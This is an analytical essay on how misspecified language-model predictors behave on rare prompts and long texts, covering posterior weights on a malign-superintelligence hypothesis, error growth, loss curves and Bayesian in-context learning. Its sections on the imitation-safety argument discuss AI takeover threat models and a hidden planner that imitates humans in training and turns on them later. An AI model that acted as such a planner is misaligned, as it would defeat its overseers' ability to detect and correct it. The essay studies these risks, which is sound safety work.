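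According to the paper, a model "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution" if all we know about it is that someone trained it to predict. Even a good predictor would probably model distant parts of the world less accurately, because they contribute little to predicting tokens. The paper also lists as an open problem what happens as prompts describe less likely events, from a fall in chip production to the spontaneous melting of every AI. One proposed test is to change the number of spatial dimensions in an electromagnetism textbook to seven. A model might continue with the correct physics for seven dimensions, with science fiction, or with the original textbook as if nothing had changed.

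In early 2023, GPT-3.5 seemed to write as if from its own time even when the prompt asked for text from the future. That is weak evidence about current models, but it illustrates a gap in the argument. A low average loss implies accurate forecasts in common contexts. It is little evidence of accuracy after prompts that are rare by design, which is where the plan needs it.

Adding a hypothesis with a small weight can raise a predictor's log loss only slightly. Let q be a predictor, and let s be the hypothesis that a malign superintelligence already exists and arranges for us to see whatever our prompt describes. On any text, a new predictor that gives s a weight m and q a weight 1 − m has a total log loss at most −ln(1 − m) higher than q's. If m is one in a million, this is about a millionth of a nat for the whole text, which no training run could detect.

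Now take a prompt to which q gives a probability e of one in ten million. The paper's worst case is that the superintelligence can fake any observation, so s gives the prompt a probability of about 1. By Bayes' rule, the weight of s after the prompt is:

m / (m + (1 − m)·e) ≈ 91%

If m were one in a billion, the weight of s would be only 1%. The two predictors are practically indistinguishable on ordinary text, but one continues this prompt as a malign superintelligence would and the other almost never does.

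*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a prompt becomes dangerous once the predictor gives it a lower probability than the possibility that a malign superintelligence already exists. The predictor's probabilities may differ from ours. For example, it might give nuclear war a much lower probability than we do, which would make a prompt about nuclear war riskier than it looks to us. The paper suggests asking the model for the relevant probabilities before using it to predict the future, though this is harder for prompts about an alternative present.

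Misspecification makes the floor less predictable, because training barely constrains probabilities this small. This weakens both the paper's warning and the plan. An exact Bayesian with a known prior would switch to the malign explanation at a definite point, but a real network might switch much earlier, never switch, or treat the prompt as fiction. The danger is still possible, but it doesn't follow from the network being a good predictor.

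Supporters' best reply is that networks generalize. If the same rules govern common and rare contexts and the network has learned those rules, its accuracy on common contexts carries over to rare ones. This surely happens often, or the models would be useless on new prompts. But it depends on how the network represents the rules. Sharing a parameter between two coins helps if they have the same bias. If they don't, it makes the predictions worse, but this barely raises the average loss when one of the coins is rare. Accuracy on improbable prompts therefore has to be tested on such prompts, and when a prompt describes a world that never existed, nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

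The paper recommends asking the model for less, by trying increasingly unlikely prompts and stopping as soon as the answers stop improving. This is sensible under misspecification too, because it keeps prompts closer to the contexts that training covered, but it means giving up the more ambitious uses.

### Conditioning is not intervening

Even accurate forecasts after every prompt may not answer a question about the effect of a single change. Suppose the prompt is a report that the world's chip factories have closed. A good predictor has to account for why they closed, and war is one possible reason, so the continuation may describe a world at war. Someone who wants to know how AI research would have gone if the closures had been the only change would not learn that from such a continuation.

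That question is a counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) sets out the standard method for answering one, which is to infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, change the action, and then predict the outcome using the same causal mechanism. A predictor can infer circumstances from the observation in a prompt, but the prompt doesn't by itself change one thing and hold the others fixed. Observational data alone generally can't determine the answer either.

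*World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their environments, explains that several models can fit the observed data perfectly and still give completely different counterfactual predictions. A simulated sequence of events can be internally coherent but wrong about cause and effect. This can happen even when the true model is in the class, as with the coin that might switch its bias after a million flips.

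How much this matters depends on what the prompt is for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says explicitly that its prompts are observations, not facts about the world, and for some purposes observations are enough. For example, a valid mathematical proof is just as useful if the imagined mathematicians wrote it during a war. But a recommendation about which AI policies would work depends on getting cause and effect right.

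### Intervals with the wrong coverage

Even for questions that the data can answer, a misspecified posterior may give a misleading margin of error. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage is the share of datasets for which the interval contains the value it is supposed to estimate. In a well-behaved realizable problem with plenty of data, the coverage is also about 95%.

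Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that this agreement no longer holds when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting value, but its width reflects how noisy the data would be if the model were true, while the actual error depends on how noisy the data are.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and writes down each result four times. A learner that allows any bias, but treats the 4,000 records as separate tosses, correctly estimates the probability of heads to be near 1/2. But it counts four times as much evidence as there is, so its 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains 1/2 in only about 67% of datasets. Copied web pages can have the same effect on a learner that treats each copy as new evidence.

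The same kind of interval can also be wider than it needs to be. When heads and tails strictly alternate, the share of heads stays closer to 1/2 than it would for independent tosses, and the interval always contains 1/2.

Statisticians often correct the interval's width with a "sandwich" standard error, which uses the variation in the data. For the copied tosses, a version that groups the records in fours gives an interval of the right width. This corrects coverage only for the pseudo-true value, the parameter of the closest model. With the two coins that had to share a probability, more data would narrow the interval around 0.899, and it would almost never contain the second coin's 0.2. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) quotes a warning from the economist Ulrich Müller (2013) that such inference makes sense only if the pseudo-true value is what one wants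 to know.

### When to act on the closest model

If the only goal is a low log loss on the training mix, the closest model is by definition the right one to use. For any other goal, someone has to argue that the pseudo-true value is close enough to the quantity that matters. Andrews and colleagues ask when a Bayesian who admits that the model is wrong should still act as if its pseudo-true value were correct. They assume unlimited data, which removes sampling noise, and they put a prior on the model's errors. They study linear models and measure closeness by a weighted squared distance instead of KL divergence.

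Suppose two enormous studies estimate the effect of a treatment and get 0 and 2, but under the model both measure the same effect. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is 1. The decision-maker thinks that the effect could be almost anything, and that the studies' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance c. The posterior for the effect is then centred at 1 with variance c/2. As c shrinks, the posterior concentrates on 1, even though the observed disagreement becomes less and less probable under the prior.

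Now we mix in a broader prior, in which the errors have a variance of 1, with a weight of one in a million. If c is 0.01, the disagreement between the studies favours the broader prior by about 10^42 to 1, so it ends up with practically all the weight. The standard deviation for the effect rises from 0.07 to 0.71. Andrews and colleagues proved that, in their setting, when the data contradict the model, adding any fixed prior that allows errors of every size and direction, at any weight above zero, stops the posterior from concentrating. As c approaches zero, the decision-maker's beliefs approach those that the added prior alone would have implied.

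Concentration is fragile because it depends on what the prior implies about errors the studies share. The studies' disagreement reveals an error in the difference between them, but a shared error would shift the estimated effect without adding to the disagreement. To settle on 1, the decision-maker has to believe that the shared error is nearly zero despite having seen that the other error is large. A normal prior with a small variance implies this because its tails are thin. Someone with this prior who learns that the total error exceeds some threshold expects it to be barely above the threshold. Priors with heavier tails don't imply this, and with several of them the posterior stays spread out even as c goes to zero.

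Nobody wants to know a neural network's parameters for their own sake, so these results don't transfer directly to language models. But the results do undermine the common inference that a Bayesian with enough data should act on the closest model because the posterior ends up there. A posterior over a misspecified class ends up there because the class excludes the possibility that every model in it is wrong. A decision-maker who gives that possibility even a tiny weight may reach a very different conclusion.

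Andrews and colleagues also offer a more robust interval, which is centred on the pseudo-true value and widens as the model fits worse. For the two studies, the 95% interval runs from about −11.7 to 13.7, even though both have unlimited data. With more studies, it would usually be much narrower. The interval's coverage is an average over the prior, and it is guaranteed only if errors, after weighting, are equally likely in every direction. If studies tend to share a bias, the interval can be far too narrow, because a shared bias doesn't make them disagree.

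## How small errors grow over a long text

A language model writes by sampling a token from its forecast, adding it to the text and forecasting again, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later forecast. The last section covered errors in single forecasts, but someone who asks for a program or a ten-page report needs the whole output to be right.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the traditional, pessimistic view of how errors grow in imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. An imitator that goes wrong with probability e at each step has a chance of up to H·e of going wrong somewhere in H steps. After its first mistake, it may face situations that the expert never demonstrated and get every remaining step wrong, so the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of H. Some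 researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this compounding is a fundamental limit on generating text token by token. More recent results suggest that the growth of errors depends a lot on whether the model class contains the truth.

### Measuring the error in a whole text

Let P(x) be the true probability of a whole text x, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is:

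D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

The sum is over every possible text of H tokens. D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no text has positive probability under both.

D limits how much worse the model's texts can be than real ones. This holds for any quality score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The gap between the average scores of real texts and the model's texts is largest when the score is 1 for every text that is more probable under P than under Q and 0 for all the others. That gap is ½·Σ|P − Q|, the total variation distance. It is at most D, which follows from writing |P − Q| as |√P − √Q|·(√P + √Q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So if D² is 0.0001, switching from real texts to the model's can lower the average of any such score by at most 0.01.

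Small errors per token can add up to a large D. If the true coin is fair and the model's coin lands heads 51% of the time, D² is 0.0001 for one toss and 0.79 for 10,000 independent tosses. The model's texts then contain about 5,100 heads instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone who counts the heads can tell which coin produced a text about 84% of the time.

### Why the error need not grow

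If the truth is in the class, log-loss training has an error bound that doesn't mention H at all. Training picks the model that gives the n training texts the highest probability. A wrong model Q can win only if it gives them at least as high a probability as the truth does. The probability that a ratio is at least 1 is no more than the expected value of its square root, so for independent texts the chance of this is at most:

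(Σ √(P·Q))ⁿ = (1 − D²/2)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n·D²/2)

If the class contains N models, adding up these chances shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner satisfies:

D² ≤ 2·ln(N/δ)/n

With a million models, a million training texts and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.000037. The average score then falls by at most 0.006, whether the texts are tweets or novels.

The bound requires that N not grow too quickly with H. If a model had separate parameters for every position, ln N would grow in proportion to H, and the bound would again grow with H. This is less of a problem for language models, which mostly reuse the same parameters at every position. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse, relative to the expert, when episodes were longer. Their simplified experiments with language generation mostly showed the same pattern,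 though less clearly.

The proof depends on realizability at one step, where the selected model must score at least as well as the true distribution. If the true distribution isn't in the class, the selected model only has to score at least as well as the other models in the class, all of which are wrong.

### How training passes over a good model

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* shows that when no model in the class is true, log-loss training can return a model whose squared whole-text error is of order min(1, H·ε²), although the class contains one with a squared error of ε². This can happen even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

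The paper proves it with a class of just two models. Here is that construction with H = 10,000. Every token is either a or b. After one prompt in 10,000, the true text is all b's, and after every other prompt it is all a's. The two models are:

- The rare-failure model is perfect except after the rare prompts, where it tosses a fair coin for every token.
- The common-slip model is perfect except after a common kind of prompt, which makes up 69% of the total. There, it starts with a b one time in five, then carries on correctly.

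| | Texts with an error | Extra log loss per text | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-failure model | 0.01% | 0.69 nats | 0.0002 |
| Common-slip model | 14% | 0.15 nats | 0.15 |

Training chooses the common-slip model, which gets about one text in seven wrong, over a model that gets one in 10,000 wrong.

This happens because log loss counts a failure once per token. On a rare prompt, the rare-failure model incurs a loss of 10,000·ln 2, or about 6,900 nats. If the texts were twice as long, that loss would double, although the model would still ruin only one text in 10,000. Hellinger distance counts a ruined text once, however long it is. So as texts get longer, training favors a model that avoids the same rare failure even if it makes more and more common slips. A rare context has too much influence here because its errors repeat at every token, whereas in the previous section it had too little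 because its weight was small.

Whether training selects the better model depends on what the text is for. The common-slip model, which training selects, averages 0.14 wrong tokens per text, compared with 0.5 for the rare-failure model, so it is the better choice when the share of correct tokens is what matters. It is the worse choice for a proof or a program, where one bad step can ruin the whole thing.

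The paper shows that the factor can be larger in the worst case, reaching H·ln W, where W is the largest ratio between a token's true probability and the probability that a model in the class gives it. If models can give probabilities arbitrarily close to zero to tokens that do occur, no finite factor holds in general.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, call the growth "a metric-induced artifact". They measure error by the KL divergence between whole texts, which equals the sum of the expected divergences of the individual forecasts, so training minimizes the same quantity. Given enough data, log-loss training gets essentially as close to the true distribution by this measure as any model in the class, at any length. The text length H multiplies only the error from having too few training texts, which more data can reduce.

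Their theorem is useful, but "artifact" seems too strong. The common-slip model has the lower KL divergence and still gets 14% of texts wrong, whichever metric is used. A small KL divergence between whole texts guarantees good scores, since no average score can fall by more than the square root of half the divergence. But a model can write excellent texts and still have a large divergence. For the rare-failure model, the guarantee allows a drop of 0.59, although the largest possible drop is 0.0001.

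### What better training could achieve

A learner with unlimited compute can avoid this growth in error. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* adapts a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares every pair of models on whole texts. Each text adds (s − 1)/(s + 1) to a candidate's penalty against a rival, where s is the square root of the ratio of the rival's probability for that text to the candidate's. This amount lies between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate. The estimator picks the candidate whose largest penalty against any rival is smallest. In the two-model example, the rare texts add 0.0001 to the rare-failure model's penalty and the common ones subtract 0.039, so the estimator picks that model.

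With enough data, the estimator's squared error is provably at most 68 times that of the best model in the class. This factor is large for short texts, but it doesn't grow with the length of the text. However, the estimator requires comparing every pair of settings, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

Changing the per-token loss won't remove the growth in general. The paper proves that any method that fits a model position by position can increase the error by a factor of order H, even with exact knowledge of the true distribution, because the obstacle is the token-by-token objective. But the proof uses a class with separate parameters for each position, in which the best model has a squared error of only 2^(−H). For 100 tokens that is about 10^(−30), which would still be negligible if it were a hundred times larger. So the theorem rules out a better worst-case factor for these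 methods, but it doesn't show that they all make errors large enough to matter. The two-model example is more worrying for ordinary log loss.

The third result concerns autoregressive linear models, which compute each forecast from fixed features of the text and learn only how to weight them. Under a standard cryptographic assumption (roughly, that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden odd-or-even rule in noisy data), no efficient algorithm achieves a constant or even a logarithmic factor for all such models. But for texts with only two possible tokens, fitting blocks of K tokens at a time reduces the factor to about H/K, though the computation grows exponentially with K.

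That left a wide gap between logarithmic and linear growth. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues closed much of it with an efficient algorithm whose factor is of order √H, or the number of parameters if that is smaller. The algorithm reweights the training texts so that a few very badly fitting ones can't dominate the direction of learning. They also proved that no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can beat √H in general, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for all problems in NP.

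To see the scale, take a best available squared error of 0.0001 and texts of 10,000 tokens, leaving out all constants:

| Growth factor | Squared error | Largest possible drop in an average score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| √H | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| H | 1 | 1, so no guarantee |

The constants matter here. In the two-model example, the squared error grew by a factor of about 730, not 10,000.

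The square-root result also assumes a much simpler setting than a real language model's. It requires two possible tokens, fixed features and bounded parameters, which keep every forecast between about 12% and 88%. Real models have huge vocabularies, learn their own features and are often nearly certain of the next token. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner could do better by returning a model from outside the class. All of these lower bounds describe the worst case, so we can't use them to work out how fast errors grow in any particular network.

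### Is a good imitator as safe as the people it imitates?

An imitator of humans might seem about as safe as the humans if it imitates them well enough. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this claim about extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well, so they probably won't do this.

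The closeness this assumes is in behaviour: Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as "indistinguishability from humans". They don't put a number on it, but Hellinger distance offers a natural way to do so. Let p be the probability that a human's output causes some disaster, and q the probability that the imitator's does. Sorting texts into disastrous and harmless ones can't increase the distance between the distributions, so:

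√q ≤ √p + D

If a human would never cause the disaster, the imitator causes it with probability at most D². If D² is 0.0001, that is at most one text in 10,000.

The growth results weaken the argument if we read it as a guarantee. A low log loss per token doesn't imply a small D over a long text, and when the class is misspecified, training may not select the model with the smallest D. If the squared error has grown to 1, the inequality gives no useful information about disasters.

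However, even without any growth in errors, the guarantee was too weak to rule out extinction. A limit of one disaster in 10,000 texts would still allow a hundred in a million, and people ask language models for far more texts than that. Anyone who finds the argument convincing must be relying on something else, presumably that taking over the world requires extraordinarily specific actions that a model is unlikely to produce by accident. I think this is the better reading of the argument, and the growth results hardly affect it.

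A large D means that some test can tell the imitator from a human, but the difference may be harmless. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which one parameter controls both ordinary texts, which are fair coin tosses, and a rare kind of text, which is all heads. With texts of 10,000 tokens, log-loss training raises the parameter to fit the rare texts, which makes the squared error about 300 times larger than necessary. The coin then lands heads 50.25% of the time. Someone who counts the heads in a whole text could identify the source about 60% of the time, but the errors aren't directed at any goal.

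To take over the world, an imitator would have to make thousands of errors that all serve the same plan. A larger average error makes this more feasible but not necessarily likely, so anyone arguing that imitators are dangerous needs a separate reason to expect the errors to be coordinated. Most of the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter discuss offer such a reason, usually that the imitator contains a subroutine pursuing its own goals.

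David Krueger objects that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the first instead of the second. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data easily distinguish human plans from optimal ones, and that an advanced learner will probably move to a better explanation if one is nearby. This is less reassuring if the better explanation is outside the class, or if the learner can reduce its loss more by using its limited capacity elsewhere.

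They also address the worry that a hidden planner might imitate humans during training and turn on them later. Such a planner, they argue, adds nothing to accuracy, so training would tend to reuse its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. Misspecification may strengthen this argument, because a predictor that still makes errors would benefit more from the reuse than a perfect one.

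Critics also object that no human has ever had the option of taking total control, so there are no data on what a person would do. This is the problem of rare contexts again, and a longer record of ordinary behaviour won't solve it. However, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that when an imitator can ask a human for help, there is a bound on the probability of events that would be unlikely if the human were acting.

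Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only systems that imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider these much less dangerous than agents trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over the long term. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners trained with a penalty on their KL divergence from a purely predictive model. They found that when the predictive model is a Bayesian imitator, keeping this divergence small doesn't reliably control what an advanced agent does.

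## How far real language models are from the ideal predictor

How much the results on rare contexts and long texts matter depends on how far a model is from the true distribution. Nobody can measure that distance for human text. Developers can measure only the average log loss on text that the model did not see in training, which is the text's entropy plus the model's KL divergence. The entropy is the same for every model that predicts the same tokens from the same context, so the difference between two such models' losses is the difference between their KL divergences. A single model's loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy and on the KL divergence.

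### What the published losses imply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed that AI developers use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Their losses are measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), lists approximate losses of 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 at the level where models began to solve long-open mathematical problems.

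So GPT-4 was at least 0.15 nats per token from the truth on this text, because a later model did that much better. No such limit exists yet for the later model. Its divergence could be anything from 0 to 0.76, depending on the entropy:

| If the entropy is | GPT-4's divergence | Divergence at a loss of 0.76 | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% |
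| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 21% |

The measurements fit every row equally well. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the entropy of the text, and expects small improvements to matter more as models approach it. In relative terms they must, because the same improvement removes a larger share of the remaining error when less error is left. If the entropy is 0.66, a further drop of 0.05 halves the remaining error, but if it is 0.20, the same drop removes only 9%.

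Even the error in the first row is far too large for a guarantee about whole texts. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, and KL divergence gives no useful limit on the drop in average quality once the total passes 2 nats. To keep the drop below 0.1, the error would have to be under 0.000002 nats per token, which is too small to show up in OpenAI's figures because they have only two decimal places.

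### Why extrapolation doesn't find the entropy

Researchers often fit a curve to the losses of many models and extrapolate to infinite size and data. In the best-known example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated this limit at 1.69 nats per token on a broad mix of text. The limit is the entropy plus whatever divergence no model of that type can remove, and the curve can't separate the two.

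This reading can be very wrong. On the alternating coin, a learner whose models are all biased coins settles at a loss of 0.693 nats per flip. Someone who extrapolated its loss curve would conclude that the sequence is pure noise, although its true entropy is zero. In a loss curve, misspecification that no amount of scale removes looks the same as randomness in the data.

OpenAI's losses could have misled people in a similar way. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In late 2025 this would have looked like a predictor close to its limit, but the loss then fell sharply.

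Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on the fit, and a Swedish summary of METR's work, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten times.

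Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate of decline, a model at 0.76 would get there in five or six months. That rate can't last, because it would take the loss to zero in under five years, and the loss can't go below the entropy.

The fall in loss shows that the plateau wasn't the capacity limit of large neural networks. It is much weaker evidence about where that limit is, because the loss could have fallen because of larger networks, more or better data, or training that makes better use of both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would help to separate these causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed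 to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, most of the plateau was an optimization failure, in the broad sense that better models were possible but OpenAI's training didn't reach them.

The closest model depends on the mix of training text, so a developer can lower the loss on code by adding more code to the mix, without bringing the model closer to the truth about anything else. If the only test set is one company's code, a lower loss could have come about this way.

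Some people doubt the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact in the shape of the curve, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The blogger thinks an artifact is unlikely but is concerned that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 7,600 nats. The loss per token is 0.76 if the tokenizer splits the file into 10,000 tokens but 0.58 if it splits it into 13,000, even though the model predicted the file no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a direct comparison makes their loss per token look too low.

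In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

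### Errors that more scale may not remove

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, has a simple example of a badly fitting model family. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. If one prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of" and another is the same but starts with "He", the correct next words are "her" and "his". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to make the same forecast for both. If it gives "her" a probability of h, it is wrong 1 − h of the time on the first prompt and at least h of the time on the second. Its average error rate over the two prompts is therefore at least one half, however much training data it has.

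Modern networks handle this example easily because they can read back through many thousands of words, but they have other limits, such as the amount of computation they can do per token. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers before it makes a forecast. Suppose a web page gives a password followed by its SHA-256 hash, a random-looking 256-bit code that anyone can compute from the password. An ideal predictor has no uncertainty about the hash, but a network that can't compute it within its layers loses 177 nats on it. One such hash in every 10,000 tokens would add 0.018 nats per token to the network's divergence, nearly as much as OpenAI's models gained per year before 2026.

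A larger network might learn to compute the hash, but a text could also give the hash first and the password second. If only one plausible password fits, the ideal forecast again gives it nearly all the probability, and a network would have to break the hash to match that forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting human text can require far more intelligence than writing it. The case is an equally good argument that no real network will ever be the ideal predictor.

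Letting a model write out intermediate steps gives it more computation for a problem, which helps someone who wants an answer. It doesn't remove the error measured by log loss on existing text, because the model has to predict the next token on the page, and most pages leave out these steps.

Limited context causes a related problem. A model that reads one file of a program at a time has to guess the names of functions defined in another file. If we supply the other file, the loss falls both because the model can forecast better and because the text itself has become more predictable. Longer contexts may work like the longer memories in Shalizi's example, where what is still missing adds little to the loss on average but occasionally adds a lot.

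Much of what determines a text was never written down. A doctor's note, for example, depends on a patient whom the note only partly describes. This adds to the entropy and not to the divergence, because the ideal predictor of text has no access to the patient either and must average over all the patients who might have led to the note so far. A real model has difficulty getting that average right because the correct weights depend on how common each kind of patient is and how doctors write about them, and both change over time. Nobody can sample next year's text this year, so a predictor trained on any amount of past text may have the wrong weights.

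### Do trained networks update like Bayesians?

Many arguments about ideal predictors treat the network as a Bayesian reasoner that weighs hypotheses about where its prompt came from. To check whether real networks do this, researchers can study in-context learning, in which a trained network picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose every document comes from one of many sources, and the reader isn't told which. Then the true distribution of the next token is:

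p(next | text so far) = Σ p(source | text so far) · p(next | source, text so far)

The weights in this sum are posterior probabilities. A network that matched the true distribution would therefore make the same forecasts as a Bayesian who knew all the sources, however it computed them. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) built on this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They proved that, for artificial text in which each document has a hidden concept, an ideal predictor would infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt, even though such prompts look unlike the training documents. But their proof assumes that the network matches the training distribution exactly, so it is also a limit argument.

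*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without that assumption. Each prompt contained noisy examples of a linear relationship, and the transformer had to predict the next value. The relationships in the training data came from a fixed collection, whose size the researchers varied. With a small collection, the network behaved like a Bayesian who believes only those relationships exist. When the collection had more than about 2^14 (some 16,000) relationships, the network behaved more like a Bayesian who thinks any relationship is possible, and it did well on relationships it had never seen.

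The ideal predictor for that training data would have kept to the finite collection of relationships, since no others occurred in it. The network moved away from the ideal and became more useful to people who rely on generalization. Anyone who had reasoned from the limit would have predicted that the network would fail on new relationships, so the ideal was a poor guide to what it would do.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for Bayesian behaviour in large commercial and open models. They used a property that any Bayesian learner has if the order of the data doesn't matter under its hypotheses. If the learner samples the next observation from its own forecast and updates on it, the forecast may change, but the average change is zero.

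After seven heads and three tails, the learner with coins of 1/3 and 2/3 forecasts heads with probability 11/17, or 0.647. An imagined head would raise the forecast to 0.657, and an imagined tail would lower it to 0.630. Because the learner imagines heads with probability 11/17, its average forecast after one imagined toss is still 0.647. Imagined data contain no new information, so this updating can't explain a forecast that drifts on average as the learner reads its own output.

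Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin tosses, with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. They compared the drift with the range expected from a reference Bayesian. Most models stayed within that range over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100. In a second experiment, with 100 draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. In a third experiment, the prompt listed 80 imaginary patients, each with or without a symptom and with or without a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

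They also checked how quickly the models became more certain. A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks at a known rate as it sees more tosses. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues showed that the models they tested don't update like a Bayesian who *knows that order is irrelevant*, which is a bit narrower than their conclusion that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Suppose a learner has seen six tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, and now considers strict alternation and a fair coin equally likely. Its forecast for heads is 75% on the next toss and 25% on the one after. Because these forecasts differ, it fails the test, even though it follows Bayes' rule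 exactly. A predictor of web text has good reason to suspect that a list of zeros and ones contains a pattern or is about to end. Falck and colleagues allow for some of this. They note that even a small chance of leaving the task at each step adds up over a long run (at 1% per step, it reaches 63% after 100 steps), so they rely mainly on short runs and remove outliers.

Two later papers point towards a compromise. Chlon and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, trace the failures to how transformers encode token positions, which makes forecasts depend on order. They argue that the forecasts are close to optimal when averaged over orderings. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, study artificial tasks like those of Raventós and colleagues. They could predict a transformer's forecasts almost perfectly,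 throughout training, as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one based on the memorised training tasks and one based on the general rule behind them. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. Small transformers on clean tasks therefore look Bayesian, but nobody chose their prior, which comes from the architecture and the training. Whether large models look Bayesian on real text is an open question, and the systems that Falck and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

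A perfect score on the martingale test wouldn't show that a model is close to the truth, because the test compares the model's forecasts only with each other. The learner that became certain the coin had a 0.75 chance of heads, when it really landed heads 55% of the time, would pass.

### One network instead of an average

In-context learning concerns hypotheses about the prompt. A Bayesian would also be uncertain about the network's parameters and would average the forecasts of all the networks that fit the training data. Gradient training, the standard method, produces only one network.

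Averaging helps with log loss because the logarithm is concave. For any set of forecasts q:

−ln(average of q) ≤ average of (−ln q)

The average forecast's loss is therefore never higher than its members' average loss, and it is strictly lower whenever they assign different probabilities to what occurs. This is why Kim and colleagues could lower their loss by averaging separately trained networks. Such an average only roughly approximates a posterior. Even an exact posterior over a network's parameters isn't always the best predictor, since researchers often get better forecasts by changing the posterior's learning rate.

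The larger loss may be the information about uncertainty. Suppose two learners give heads a probability of 1/2. One puts all its probability on a fair coin, while the other splits it equally between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails. Their forecasts for a single toss are identical, but if each generates ten tosses in a row, the second will always produce ten identical results. Falck and colleagues use the same idea to recover a learner's uncertainty from the continuations it generates.

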